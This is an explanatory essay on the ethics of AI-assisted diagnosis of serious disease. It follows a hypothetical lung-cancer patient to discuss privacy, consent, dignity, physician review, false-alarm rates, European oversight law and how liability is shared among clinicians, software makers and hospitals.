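# Ethical requirements for AI-assisted diagnosis of serious disease: patient privacy, dignity and clinician responsibility

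## How AI enters a diagnosis, and which duties apply

In AI-assisted diagnosis, software interprets an image, a test result or a patient's history, and a clinician uses its output. Most of it happens in radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and other scans. *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, an article on the trade news site AuntMinnie, reports that over three-quarters of the AI algorithms the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved are radiology tools. These tools pick out strokes on brain scans, tumours on mammograms and small growths in the lungs.

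Doctors must keep what they learn about a patient confidential, tell the patient what matters, obtain consent, treat the patient with dignity, practise competently and answer for the result. These duties predate AI and formally still apply, but AI has changed who is in a position to fulfil them, because a company writes the software, a hospital buys it, and a clinician who did neither signs the report. Most professional guidance still places responsibility on that clinician. For example, the World Medical Association, the international federation of doctors' associations, wants a "physician in the loop", a licensed physician who reviews AI outputs and has final authority before they affect care.

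### One patient's scan

A hypothetical patient, a 62-year-old former smoker, has had a cough for two months. Her family doctor suspects lung cancer and sends her for a chest CT scan, which uses X-rays to build cross-sectional pictures.

Confidentiality applies as soon as the scan exists. The images, her name and her smoking history go into the hospital's systems, and if the software runs on a company's servers, a copy may leave the hospital. The duty goes back to the Hippocratic Oath, in which physicians swear to keep secret what they see and hear among the sick. It is also practical, since patients who fear exposure withhold information their doctors need. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to confirm that patient information stays in Australia. Australian law allows processing abroad under equivalent protections,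 but according to the guide, clinicians can seldom judge whether the protections are equivalent.

She agreed to the scan. Did she agree to have software interpret it? Informed consent rests on the idea that a competent adult decides what happens to her own body and needs the relevant facts to do so. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 laid this down for experiments, after the trial of Nazi doctors, and Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, extends it to medical care in general. The Council of Europe, in *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship*, calls it a difficult question whether clinicians should disclose every use of AI. Doctors consult charts and risk models all the time without mentioning them, but software that interprets a scan and recommends a classification supplies something more like expertise. The Australian guide is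 less hesitant. It makes clinicians responsible for ensuring that patients know about the AI, its purpose and its risks, and leaves the form of consent largely to the hospital. (Courts have their own tests of what a doctor must disclose.)

Within minutes, the software analyses the scan and moves it up the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. This is a clinical decision because it moves other patients' scans down. The Royal College of Radiologists found in its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* that four-fifths of the heads of UK radiology departments know of patients whose condition worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. The duty here is therefore competent care. The Hippocratic physician promises to help the sick according to his ability and judgement, and Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention requires care to meet professional standards. However, Article 4 was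 written with health professionals in mind, and the Council of Europe finds it unclear whether the same standards bind the companies that develop and sell AI systems.

The software also marks a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung that is usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. A radiologist examines the spot and the rest of the chest, then writes the report. Competence at this step includes being able to examine the images without the mark. When a manufacturer asked for lighter review of such products, the American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that the main clinical users should have the training to interpret images independently of the device.

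A radiologist who signs a report must answer for it. Doctors have long claimed the right to govern their own judgements, and in return they must account for those judgements to patients and to one another. The Australian guide explicitly extends this duty to software, telling clinicians to recognise that they are accountable for every AI output that informs a decision, a finding or a record.

A clinician can be responsible for a result without being liable for it. *Responsibility* is the duty to act well and to answer for the outcome, whether or not a court could enforce it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and in negligence it usually depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. If the nodule was so faint that the software did not mark it and the radiologist missed it, as most competent radiologists would have, the patient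 probably has no negligence claim against the radiologist. She can still expect an honest account of what happened, and the hospital still has good reason to find out why both the software and the radiologist missed it. Physicians themselves see liability as unsettled. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 31% ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory steps that would raise their trust in AI, more than chose any other.

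Someone then has to tell her, but she may read the result before her doctor contacts her. According to Scientific American, the 21st Century Cures Act mandates immediate online access to test results in the United States. Patients now open nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan has seen them, according to *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). She may well learn from her phone that she has a "suspicious" nodule, in the evening, when she has nobody to ask about it.

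The duty here is to respect her dignity. Its philosophical source is Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The Declaration of Geneva, the modern successor to the Hippocratic Oath, has doctors pledge to respect the patient's autonomy and dignity. In practice, this means giving her time, privacy and a person who can answer her questions, and listening to her. The Council of Europe warns that measurements can take on a "veneer of certainty" and push aside the patient's own account of how she is. For instance, a diameter in millimetres and a risk score don't show that she looks after a husband with dementia and would need to plan for him before any operation.

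The scan stays in the archive afterwards, and a company or research group may want to use it to train the next model. That would be *secondary use*, the use of patient data for something other than that patient's care. Confidentiality and consent apply again, and her agreement to a scan for her cough does not obviously cover this use. The Australian guide calls for explicit consent to secondary use. It also warns that data shared for training could later allow someone to link a supposedly anonymous record back to the patient.

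### What the software does

The lung patient's care involved two kinds of software. One was triage software, which flags scans that may need urgent attention and moves them forward. Manufacturers seeking US clearance for it must stress that it is not for detecting or diagnosing disease, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But triage is not fully separate from detection, because software cannot rank a scan as urgent without some estimate of what is on it. The US rule therefore calls for evidence of the underlying algorithm's accuracy as well as evidence on triage itself, such as a shorter time to review, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. In the UK, 26% of radiology departments use AI to prioritise images.

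Detection software marks findings such as a suspicious patch of breast tissue or a lung nodule, and related products also help to characterise them, for instance by estimating how likely a lesion is to be cancer. Detection is the most common use of AI, in place in 58% of UK departments. In the United States, Wintermark, Allen and colleagues (2026) found in *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* that 81% of the departments they surveyed used AI of some kind, mostly for stroke. In a US survey of 215 breast radiologists reported by AuntMinnie, about 47% had brought in cancer-detection tools. The supply is growing quickly. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. However, many radiologists may seldom use the tools their departments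 own. In a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 57% did not use AI routinely, as HealthExec reported in *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*.

General-purpose models such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take a written history and test results and propose a diagnosis in any field of medicine. Estimates of how many doctors use them this way depend heavily on the question asked. Only 17% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. Yet about 65% of US doctors used a single medical chatbot, OpenEvidence, in April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which cites NBC News. Many doctors who ask a chatbot what else might explain a cough probably think of it as looking something up. This matters for consent,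 because few of them would think to mention it to the patient. The Hastings Center's bioethics briefing *AI in Healthcare* points out that the same facts can yield different diagnoses when the instructions to the model change. Similar technology is also moving into imaging. Aidoc has a product that drafts a complete radiology report from the images, which was still investigational in late 2026 according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

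An *autonomous diagnostic system* gives a result that people can act on without a clinician reviewing the case first. The FDA authorised the first in any medical field in 2018, for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. Someone with a high-school education and a few hours' training can operate it, and such eye systems had reached hundreds of US practices by 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that can close a breast-screening case by itself. Exams it classifies as clearly normal need no radiologist, while at least one radiologist still reads every other exam (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). Vara says around 97% of screening images turn out normal, a figure repeated in The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears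 mammograms alone*, so a large share of exams could in principle go unread by a radiologist. Autonomous systems remain the rarest of the four kinds, and they are the only kind for which a doctor's check cannot be counted on as a safeguard.

### Why errors weigh more in serious disease

All diagnostic software makes mistakes. A mistake about a mild rash is mostly a nuisance, but a missed lung cancer can kill, because surgeons can often cure a small tumour that has not spread and a cure is unlikely once it has. A false alarm also does harm, since it leads to more scans and sometimes to a biopsy, in which a doctor passes a needle through the chest wall and may collapse the lung. While they wait for the biopsy result, people tell their children and put off plans without knowing whether they have cancer.

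Manufacturers quote an AI system's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A patient who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which neither figure measures. The relevant figure is the *false discovery rate*, the share of positive results that are wrong, or the *false omission rate*, the share of negative results that are wrong.

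In a hypothetical example, software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity analyses 10,000 chest scans, of which 100 (1%) show cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Software clears the scan | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 scans that the software flags, 495 show no cancer, a false discovery rate of about 85%. Of the 9,415 it clears, 10 do show cancer, a false omission rate of about 0.1%. The false discovery rate is high, even though the software sounds at least 90% accurate, because healthy scans outnumber those with cancer 99 to 1. The same imbalance makes the false omission rate look more impressive than it is, since a device that cleared every scan without analysing it would have a rate of only 1%.

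The proportion of flagged and clear results that are wrong depends on how common cancer is among the patients scanned. Doctors refer people like the woman with the cough because they already suspect something, so cancer is more common among them than in a general screening programme. A flag on her scan is therefore more worrying than the same flag in screening, and a clear result is less reassuring. If 10% of the scans showed cancer and the software performed just as well, it would flag 1,350, of which 450 (a third) would be wrong, and clear 8,650, of which 100 (about 1.2%) would be wrong.

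Published figures for real systems are similar to the invented ones. Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today (2026) lists three autonomous eye systems with sensitivities from 87% to 96% and specificities from 88% to just over 91%. Those numbers come from separate studies with different patients, and they may not hold elsewhere. Retinal Physician reports that when researchers ran seven algorithms on the same 311,604 retinal images from US veterans, sensitivity ranged from about 86% down to about 51%, a level at which the software misses nearly half of the people it is meant to find.

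In AI-assisted diagnosis, the radiologist has to deal with the 495 false alarms. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because they must check whether each detection is real. A radiologist who answered the UK census described checking the AI's results on acute stroke scans, often concluding "that it is incorrect", and then having to explain this in the report.

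The consequences of the 10 missed cancers depend on how the hospital uses the software. If it only sorts the queue, a radiologist still reads those scans, but later. If it marks findings, the radiologist reads those scans without a mark, and may spot the tumour or may take the missing mark as reassurance. If it closes cases on its own, nobody reads the scans, and those 10 people believe they are well.

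## The view that a physician's review meets the requirements

Most medical associations would make one physician responsible for handling both the 495 false alarms and the 10 missed cancers. The physician would examine the software's output, interpret it and sign the result. The associations expect this review to catch mistakes and to give patients a person they can hold to account, and whom they can trust and talk to without understanding the software.

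The World Medical Association (WMA) sets out the fullest version of this view in its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which its General Assembly adopted in Porto in October 2025. The WMA uses "augmented intelligence" to mean AI that supports human judgement and leaves the decision to the physician. It says it also uses the term because it allows "more effective advocacy" with policymakers and regulators.

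### What the World Medical Association requires

The WMA's *physician in the loop* rule covers all AI outputs and reserves both review and final authority for a licensed physician, "rather than any user". If several professions look after the patient, the physician consults them but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. In the case of the woman with the cough, a radiologist has to examine the marked nodule before anyone acts on the mark. The radiographer who operated the scanner could not do this instead, however experienced. The radiologist must also be free to reject the mark. If her hospital penalised her for disagreeing with the software, she would not have the final authority the rule requires.

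The WMA says final responsibility for diagnosis "must always lie with the physician", as must final responsibility for choosing and giving treatment. The word "always" leaves no exception for software that outperforms doctors. That is defensible because the rule is about who is accountable for a diagnosis, and software cannot be held accountable, however accurate it becomes.

The preamble is looser, since the WMA accepts there that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" as long as humans remain accountable. It gives no examples. Measuring a nodule's diameter presumably qualifies, but autonomous systems that check the retina for diabetic damage are harder to classify. Their task is well defined, because they look for one disease and return one of a few results, but the result is a diagnosis that no physician reviews first. The preamble seems to permit such a system, while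 the definition seems to forbid it because it covers *all* outputs. The rule on final responsibility makes the strict reading a little more plausible, although a physician could in principle take responsibility for a system's results without seeing each one.

The WMA also addresses "black boxes", systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. A radiologist may see the scan and the mark the software made on it, but not know why the software put it there. The WMA wants the degree of explanation to rise with the clinical risk and the system's independence. For life-and-death decisions, it demands additional safeguards and oversight whenever a full explanation is impossible. Decisions about a suspected brain bleed are surely life-and-death, so the additional safeguards would often apply in serious disease.

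The WMA does not list these safeguards. Elsewhere it asks for testing under real conditions before wide use, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a way to track how the AI's recommendations relate to doctors' final decisions. These are the obvious candidates for the safeguards, along with a second human reader. Testing and monitoring can show a radiologist how often a system is right, but not why it marked a particular nodule.

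### From review to each duty

The WMA mostly states principles and leaves the reasoning to the reader, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct.

The argument that a physician's review ensures competent care starts from the fact that radiologists and software tend to make different mistakes. In the example of 10,000 scans, the software missed 10 of the 100 cancers. Suppose that a radiologist working alone finds 80% of cancers, and that the ones the software missed are no harder for her to find than the others. She then finds 8 of those 10. If she also accepts every correct flag, she and the software together miss only 2 of the 100 cancers. In general, the share of cancers missed by both equals the software's miss rate multiplied by the radiologist's miss rate *on the cancers that the software missed*, here 10% × 20% = 2%.

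The argument depends on that second number. If the radiologist and the software both tend to miss faint tumours, it might be 60%, and 6 cancers would go unnoticed. Giving the radiologist final authority can also do harm, because she may overrule correct flags. If she found the 8 extra cancers but dismissed 9 of the 90 that the software had correctly flagged, patients would have been slightly better off with the software alone.

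Review therefore works only if the physician can interpret the scan without help and knows where the software tends to fail. The WMA wants physicians to maintain their core skills through refresher training and simulation, and hospitals to have procedures for when the AI is unavailable. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against one's own evidence. It can lead a clinician to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the software missed something.

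The argument about who answers for the result is simpler. To answer for a diagnosis, someone has to explain it, admit a mistake, put it right and accept the consequences. Software can do none of this in the relevant sense. The people who built it could, but they have never met the patient or seen her scan. She can identify her physician, who has access to her case and a licence that a medical board can withdraw. If nobody had this duty, the software company and the hospital could each blame the other. Knowing that they will have to answer for a diagnosis also gives physicians a reason to check it carefully.

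Review also makes clearer what the patient consents to. Few patients could assess either a diagnostic algorithm or a radiologist's reading of a scan, and they accept care from people whose training and loyalty they have reason to trust. If such a person examines every output and can reject it, the software is one of her tools, and the patient's trust can extend to it. The WMA accepts a "consent for governance" of this kind where full technical understanding is impractical, though it still says patients should be informed where possible. That trust has to be justified, though. The Australian Commission tells clinicians to be ready to explain to patients that they review the AI's outputs and remain responsible for final decisions, but that explanation misleads patients if the review takes only a few seconds.

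Physician review can protect a patient's dignity because a physician can take the patient's circumstances into account. A physician who learns that a patient looks after a husband with dementia, for example, can plan her biopsy around his care. The WMA also hopes that AI will leave doctors more time with patients. This argument is weaker in radiology, where the patient usually never meets the physician who reviews the output. Her family doctor gives her the news, but he hasn't seen the software's output and very likely hasn't seen the scan. For review to protect her dignity, the two doctors have to talk to each other, or the radiologist's report has to include enough for the family doctor to answer her questions.

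The argument is weakest on privacy. By the time the radiologist opens the scan, the hospital has stored it and may have sent a copy to the software company. Examining the scan doesn't tell her where that copy is or who can open it. The WMA's rules on data include security safeguards, limits on identifiable information and independent checks by ethics committees or outside auditors. These rules mostly apply to hospitals and developers, and they would be just as necessary if no physician reviewed the output. One of them is hard to apply to diagnosis. If AI is so embedded in a service that patients cannot refuse it, the WMA wants their data to remain anonymous and non-traceable, but a hospital must be able to trace a scan to a patient to tell her what it shows.

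### The American Medical Association and the question of a licence

The American Medical Association (AMA) spent much of 2026 turning the principle into policy. Physicians' use of AI has more than doubled in three years, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). In June the AMA adopted the position that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker". Many of the June policies concern insurers, and the AMA opposes letting AI replace a physician's review in decisions about whether to cover a treatment.

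Under a June resolution on clinical tools, quoted in the blog post *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the AMA's leaders are to lobby for laws under which doctors use AI "at the direction of the treating physician". This differs from the WMA's rule in a way that matters for imaging. The woman with the cough is being treated by her family doctor, who ordered the scan but had no part in choosing the software and may not know that it exists. Taken literally, the resolution would put the family doctor in charge of how that software is used.

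Delegates had brought three resolutions about AI practising medicine to the June meeting. One, listed in the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), was titled "Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice". In the US, "scope of practice" usually refers to a long dispute over what nurses and other professionals may do without a doctor, and the same report includes a commitment to oppose unsupervised practice by nurses in the veterans' health service. Doctors' associations clearly have an interest in a rule that only physicians may review AI. That does not make the rule wrong, but most of the reasons for review would support review by any licensed professional with the right training. In the UK, specially trained radiographers already report some X-rays and mammograms. The WMA says little about why the reviewer must be a physician.

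In November 2026, the AMA presented a new policy on the boundaries of AI in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Some of its members had wanted to go further. In a proposal submitted in March and published among the AMA's meeting papers (AMA, 2026), they called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

In Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluates patients and recommends renewals of prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs, and the state planned to phase out a physician's review of each case. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, according to Penn LDI (2026), a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Some researchers want regulators to license such systems. Eric Bressman, a fellow of the institute, argues that regulators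 should license and supervise generative AI in medicine much as they do human clinicians (Penn LDI, 2026).

A licence allows a board to test its holder, attach conditions and withdraw permission, and a regulator could do all this with software. The best reply on the AMA's side is that a licence also identifies a person who has something to lose. A doctor who loses her licence loses her profession, while a company whose software loses its approval loses one product. That is a good reason not to call the software a physician, but it does not show that regulators should never let it act alone.

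The AMA itself seems to leave some room for AI to hold clinical authority. In October it published a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Bruce (2026) summarises the framework in the title *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. If a system can earn authority, presumably some system might one day have it. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that final authority always belongs to a physician, unless the AMA means a limited authority that a physician can take back.

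### Where other guidance differs

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, agrees that physicians remain responsible. It bases this position on professional ethics and sets out three "guideposts" in a position paper announced on 31 August (ACP, 2026). ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) explains them as *relationality*, the human relationship within which care takes place; *self-governance*, which includes keeping one's independent judgement; and *competence*, which covers understanding AI and not losing one's own skills to it. The ACP also argues in the paper that AI cannot be accountable (Psychiatric Times, 2026).

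The ACP relies less than the WMA on the individual doctor. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the ACP considers local governance essential because it regards the FDA's review of AI devices as still quite limited. It also wants physicians to work with clinics, hospitals and health systems to find and reduce algorithmic bias, a requirement RheumNow quotes in full. This is sensible, because a radiologist reading one scan at a time could hardly notice that the software misses more cancers in one group of patients than in another.

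The BMJ, a British medical journal, published six rules for doctors in September 2026. Konstantin Bakharev summarised them for the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, and they are more practical than anything from the associations. According to Bakharev (2026), in *Six Rules for the Safe Use of AI in a Doctor's Work*, doctors should:

- know what the system is for, and whether their institution has approved it
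- keep identifying details out of public or unapproved systems
- check the information that went in, especially if a computer copied it automatically, and look for anything the AI left out
- preferably tell the patient about the AI, and consider an alternative if the patient objects
- record which system they used, and where and how they used it
- verify the results and remain responsible for the patient's care.

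The rule on identifying details is a rare case in which an individual doctor can protect privacy directly. The advice on verification stresses checking results that conflict with the doctor's opinion. That emphasis is natural, but it will not help catch mistakes that the doctor and the software share, because the two then agree.

The four bodies disagree about telling patients that AI is being used. The Australian Commission makes it a duty of clinicians, while the WMA wants patients informed "where possible". The BMJ's experts recommend telling patients, though doctors in England have no duty to do so. The ACP finds that the profession has not reached a consensus.

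The WMA and the BMJ's experts also differ on whether a doctor may choose not to use the software. The WMA opposes making AI use a condition for a licence or for payment, which suggests that the choice belongs to the physician. The BMJ's experts warn that doctors may already face criticism for not using AI when they should have. If the experts are right, a radiologist can be faulted for following the software, overruling it or not using it, and her final authority is narrower than the WMA implies.

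### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has put a related idea into two laws. Article 14 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, and most of it is.

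Article 14 is in some ways weaker than the WMA's rule. It does not mention physicians or require anyone to review each output before it takes effect. The oversight only has to suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. A breast-screening system that closes normal cases by itself could probably comply, if the clinic's staff can monitor it, override it and switch it off. Article 14 is stronger in another way, because its requirements start with the manufacturer, and a radiologist can oversee software only if its makers gave her the means to do so.

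These duties do not yet bind the makers of medical devices. Under the AI Act of 2024, they were due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. A further change is possible, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

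Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually demand that a human step in. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data. They require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases.

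If a radiologist really decides on the diagnosis, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. This gives hospitals a reason to have a human sign every diagnosis, even if that person barely looks at it. Europe's data protection regulators foresaw this problem, and under their 2018 guidelines token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

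The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case did not involve medicine, and it is uncertain how far the reasoning applies there. But if courts did apply it to diagnosis, a cancer-risk score that radiologists almost always follow could fall under Article 22, even if a radiologist signed every report.

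### Software that acts before anyone looks

Triage software seems to break the WMA's rule whenever it is used, because it ranks scans before any physician has opened them, and the ranking affects how long patients wait. A physician who wanted to check the ranking first would have to look at all the scans, which would make the ranking unnecessary.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the harm is small and that physicians control it. Suppose the 10,000 scans are a backlog and the department reads 500 a day. In random order, a scan waits 10 days on average. If radiologists read the 585 flagged scans first, the average wait is just over half a day for those and about 10.6 days for the 9,415 cleared scans. On average, the 10 patients whose cancers the software missed wait about 14 hours longer than in random order, while the 90 whose cancers it flagged wait over nine days less. Physicians can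 also help choose the settings. If the software flagged 3,000 scans, the others would wait 13 days on average, so a department might prefer a stricter threshold for flagging, or a maximum wait for every scan.

This reply is convincing for lung cancer, where 14 hours will rarely matter, but less so for a brain bleed, which can kill within hours. Accepting it also means giving up physician review of each output before it affects care, since physicians who set a threshold are supervising a system. Triage then has to count as one of the "well-defined tasks" that AI may perform independently. Supporters of autonomous screening will ask why the same supervision isn't enough for a clearly normal mammogram. The difference is that a radiologist can still find the tumour in a queued scan, but not in a case that the software has closed.

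### One physician responsible, several parties accountable

The WMA gives the physician final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis. It also says accountability should be "shared and proportional" among developers, hospitals and physicians, without "defaulting to a single actor". These positions may contradict each other.

It need not be, if responsibility towards the patient differs from liability for the harm. Suppose an update makes the software worse at finding faint nodules, the company notices but tells nobody, and the radiologist misses a nodule that the old version would have marked. The patient needs one person who will tell her what happened and correct the report, and it makes sense for that to be a physician. But the company could owe most of the compensation, and the hospital some if it never monitored the software. The WMA's remark about a single actor comes in its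 paragraph on legal liability, which supports this interpretation. However, the WMA uses the word "accountability" for both responsibility and liability, so a hospital's lawyer could quote the statement against the radiologist, and the radiologist's lawyer could quote it in her defence. The AMA has since put forward its own liability framework, which calls for clear accountability.

Even if the wording is consistent, a physician may not control the conditions of her review. It is fair to make her answer for what she could know and control, but a radiologist seldom chooses the software alone and may have little say over how many scans she must read in a day. If she has only half a minute for each scan, she cannot meaningfully exercise her final authority. The WMA partly addresses this by calling for physicians to take part in decisions about AI from the outset, to be protected from unnecessary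 mental load and to be able to report incidents.

The BMJ's experts list five grounds on which people may criticise doctors over AI, including using an unsuitable system. They were writing for doctors, so they naturally focused on what doctors do wrong. But in most hospitals the radiologist did not buy the system. If she thinks it is unsuitable, she can usually only refuse to use it, which may also expose her to criticism.

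## The view that makers and hospitals should answer for the system

A rival view holds that responsibility should follow control, so each party answers for what it could have done differently. The radiologist would still answer for how she read the scan. The company would answer for the software, and the hospital for choosing it, installing it and checking that it keeps working.

### Who controls what

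Before the woman with the cough had her scan, the company had chosen the images used to train the software and set how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it. A lower threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the company had largely settled the balance between the two. The hospital then chose this product, connected it to its own scanners, set the radiologist's workload and may have required her to use the software.

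The radiologist often can't check what went into the software, either. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Legal and medical experts also point to triage software, which can misjudge how serious a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge. The radiologist's review may then come too late to prevent harm.

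An economic version of the argument draws on *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the software tends to miss nodules close to the heart, the company can correct this once for every hospital that uses the product. Otherwise, thousands of radiologists have to discover the weakness separately, some of them by missing a cancer.

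Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. In an interview with TechNation, he said this will often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology. He has also criticised guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which by his account would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health-law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the guidance's emphasis on physicians surprised him.

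However, if a tumour is plain to see on the scan, the radiologist could have avoided the harm more easily than the company. The principle therefore supports dividing responsibility by type of error, roughly as Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. They consider the clinician mainly responsible, for negligence, when she follows an obviously implausible output, and the maker mainly responsible when the system fails despite appropriate use. The institution may be mainly responsible if it did not test the system locally, train its staff or monitor the results. They concede that these cases overlap in practice.

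### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody may be responsible at all. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A learning system derives its rules from data, so neither its designers nor its user can predict what it will do in a new case. If the system causes harm, no one meets the usual conditions for blame.

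This could happen when the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule and the patient develops advanced cancer. Everyone involved has an honest excuse. No engineer decided that the software should ignore a nodule of that shape, the hospital tested the software and found nothing wrong, and most of the radiologist's colleagues would have missed the nodule too.

The responsibility gap is probably narrower in medicine than Matthias's argument suggests. Much diagnostic software does not keep learning freely after it is sold, so the company can test the version that hospitals will use. Its engineers cannot foresee each mistake, but they can estimate how many there will be and look for the groups of patients in whom mistakes are most common. If a company sells software knowing it will miss about one cancer in ten, others can reasonably ask it to justify that decision.

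The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish *culpability*, which means deserving blame, from other kinds of responsibility, including the duty to explain what happened. A patient can be owed an explanation and compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Similarly, the law already says that keepers of some animals may have to pay for injuries they could not have predicted. A society can also assign these duties in advance for software; otherwise, people will tend to hold the nearest person responsible.

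### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had given them little chance to practise in. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

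Tom Lawton and colleagues brought the idea into medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that a clinician who approves an AI's recommendation may absorb the liability for it despite having little part in producing it, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Similarly, according to a brief in JAMA Health Forum, physicians have to rely on tools whose workings they cannot see while bearing full accountability for the outcome, and the strain may cause burnout and more errors. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* summarises this as a "no-win" scenario.

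Having a human reviewer can also reduce regulatory scrutiny of a product. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. That is reasonable if physicians in the loop really check the output. If they lack the time, patients get neither close regulatory oversight nor careful medical review. Santangelo and colleagues similarly consider the power to override a system insufficient where staffing, time pressure or screen design makes critical review unrealistic.

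The crumple zone is a good description of a risk, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular reviewer deserved the blame, because some radiologists do miss obvious tumours. The idea is also partly a prediction about how juries and employers will behave, which researchers have begun to test in mock trials.

### What the American Medical Association wants

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a liability framework that gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework builds on the association's guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so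 much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million, with $600,000 to come from the software company and $400,000 from the radiologist's practice. The company would still owe the patient its share, but if the practice had agreed to indemnify the company in full, it could have to reimburse that $600,000 and end up paying the whole million.

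KevinMD's opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) describes vendor terms that put all the risk from a model's mistakes onto the clinician's licence. It argues that disclaiming all liability was tolerable when software only scheduled appointments, but not when software writes a suicide risk assessment. The piece calls for "real indemnification", meaning that companies should share the risk with the clinicians who use their products.

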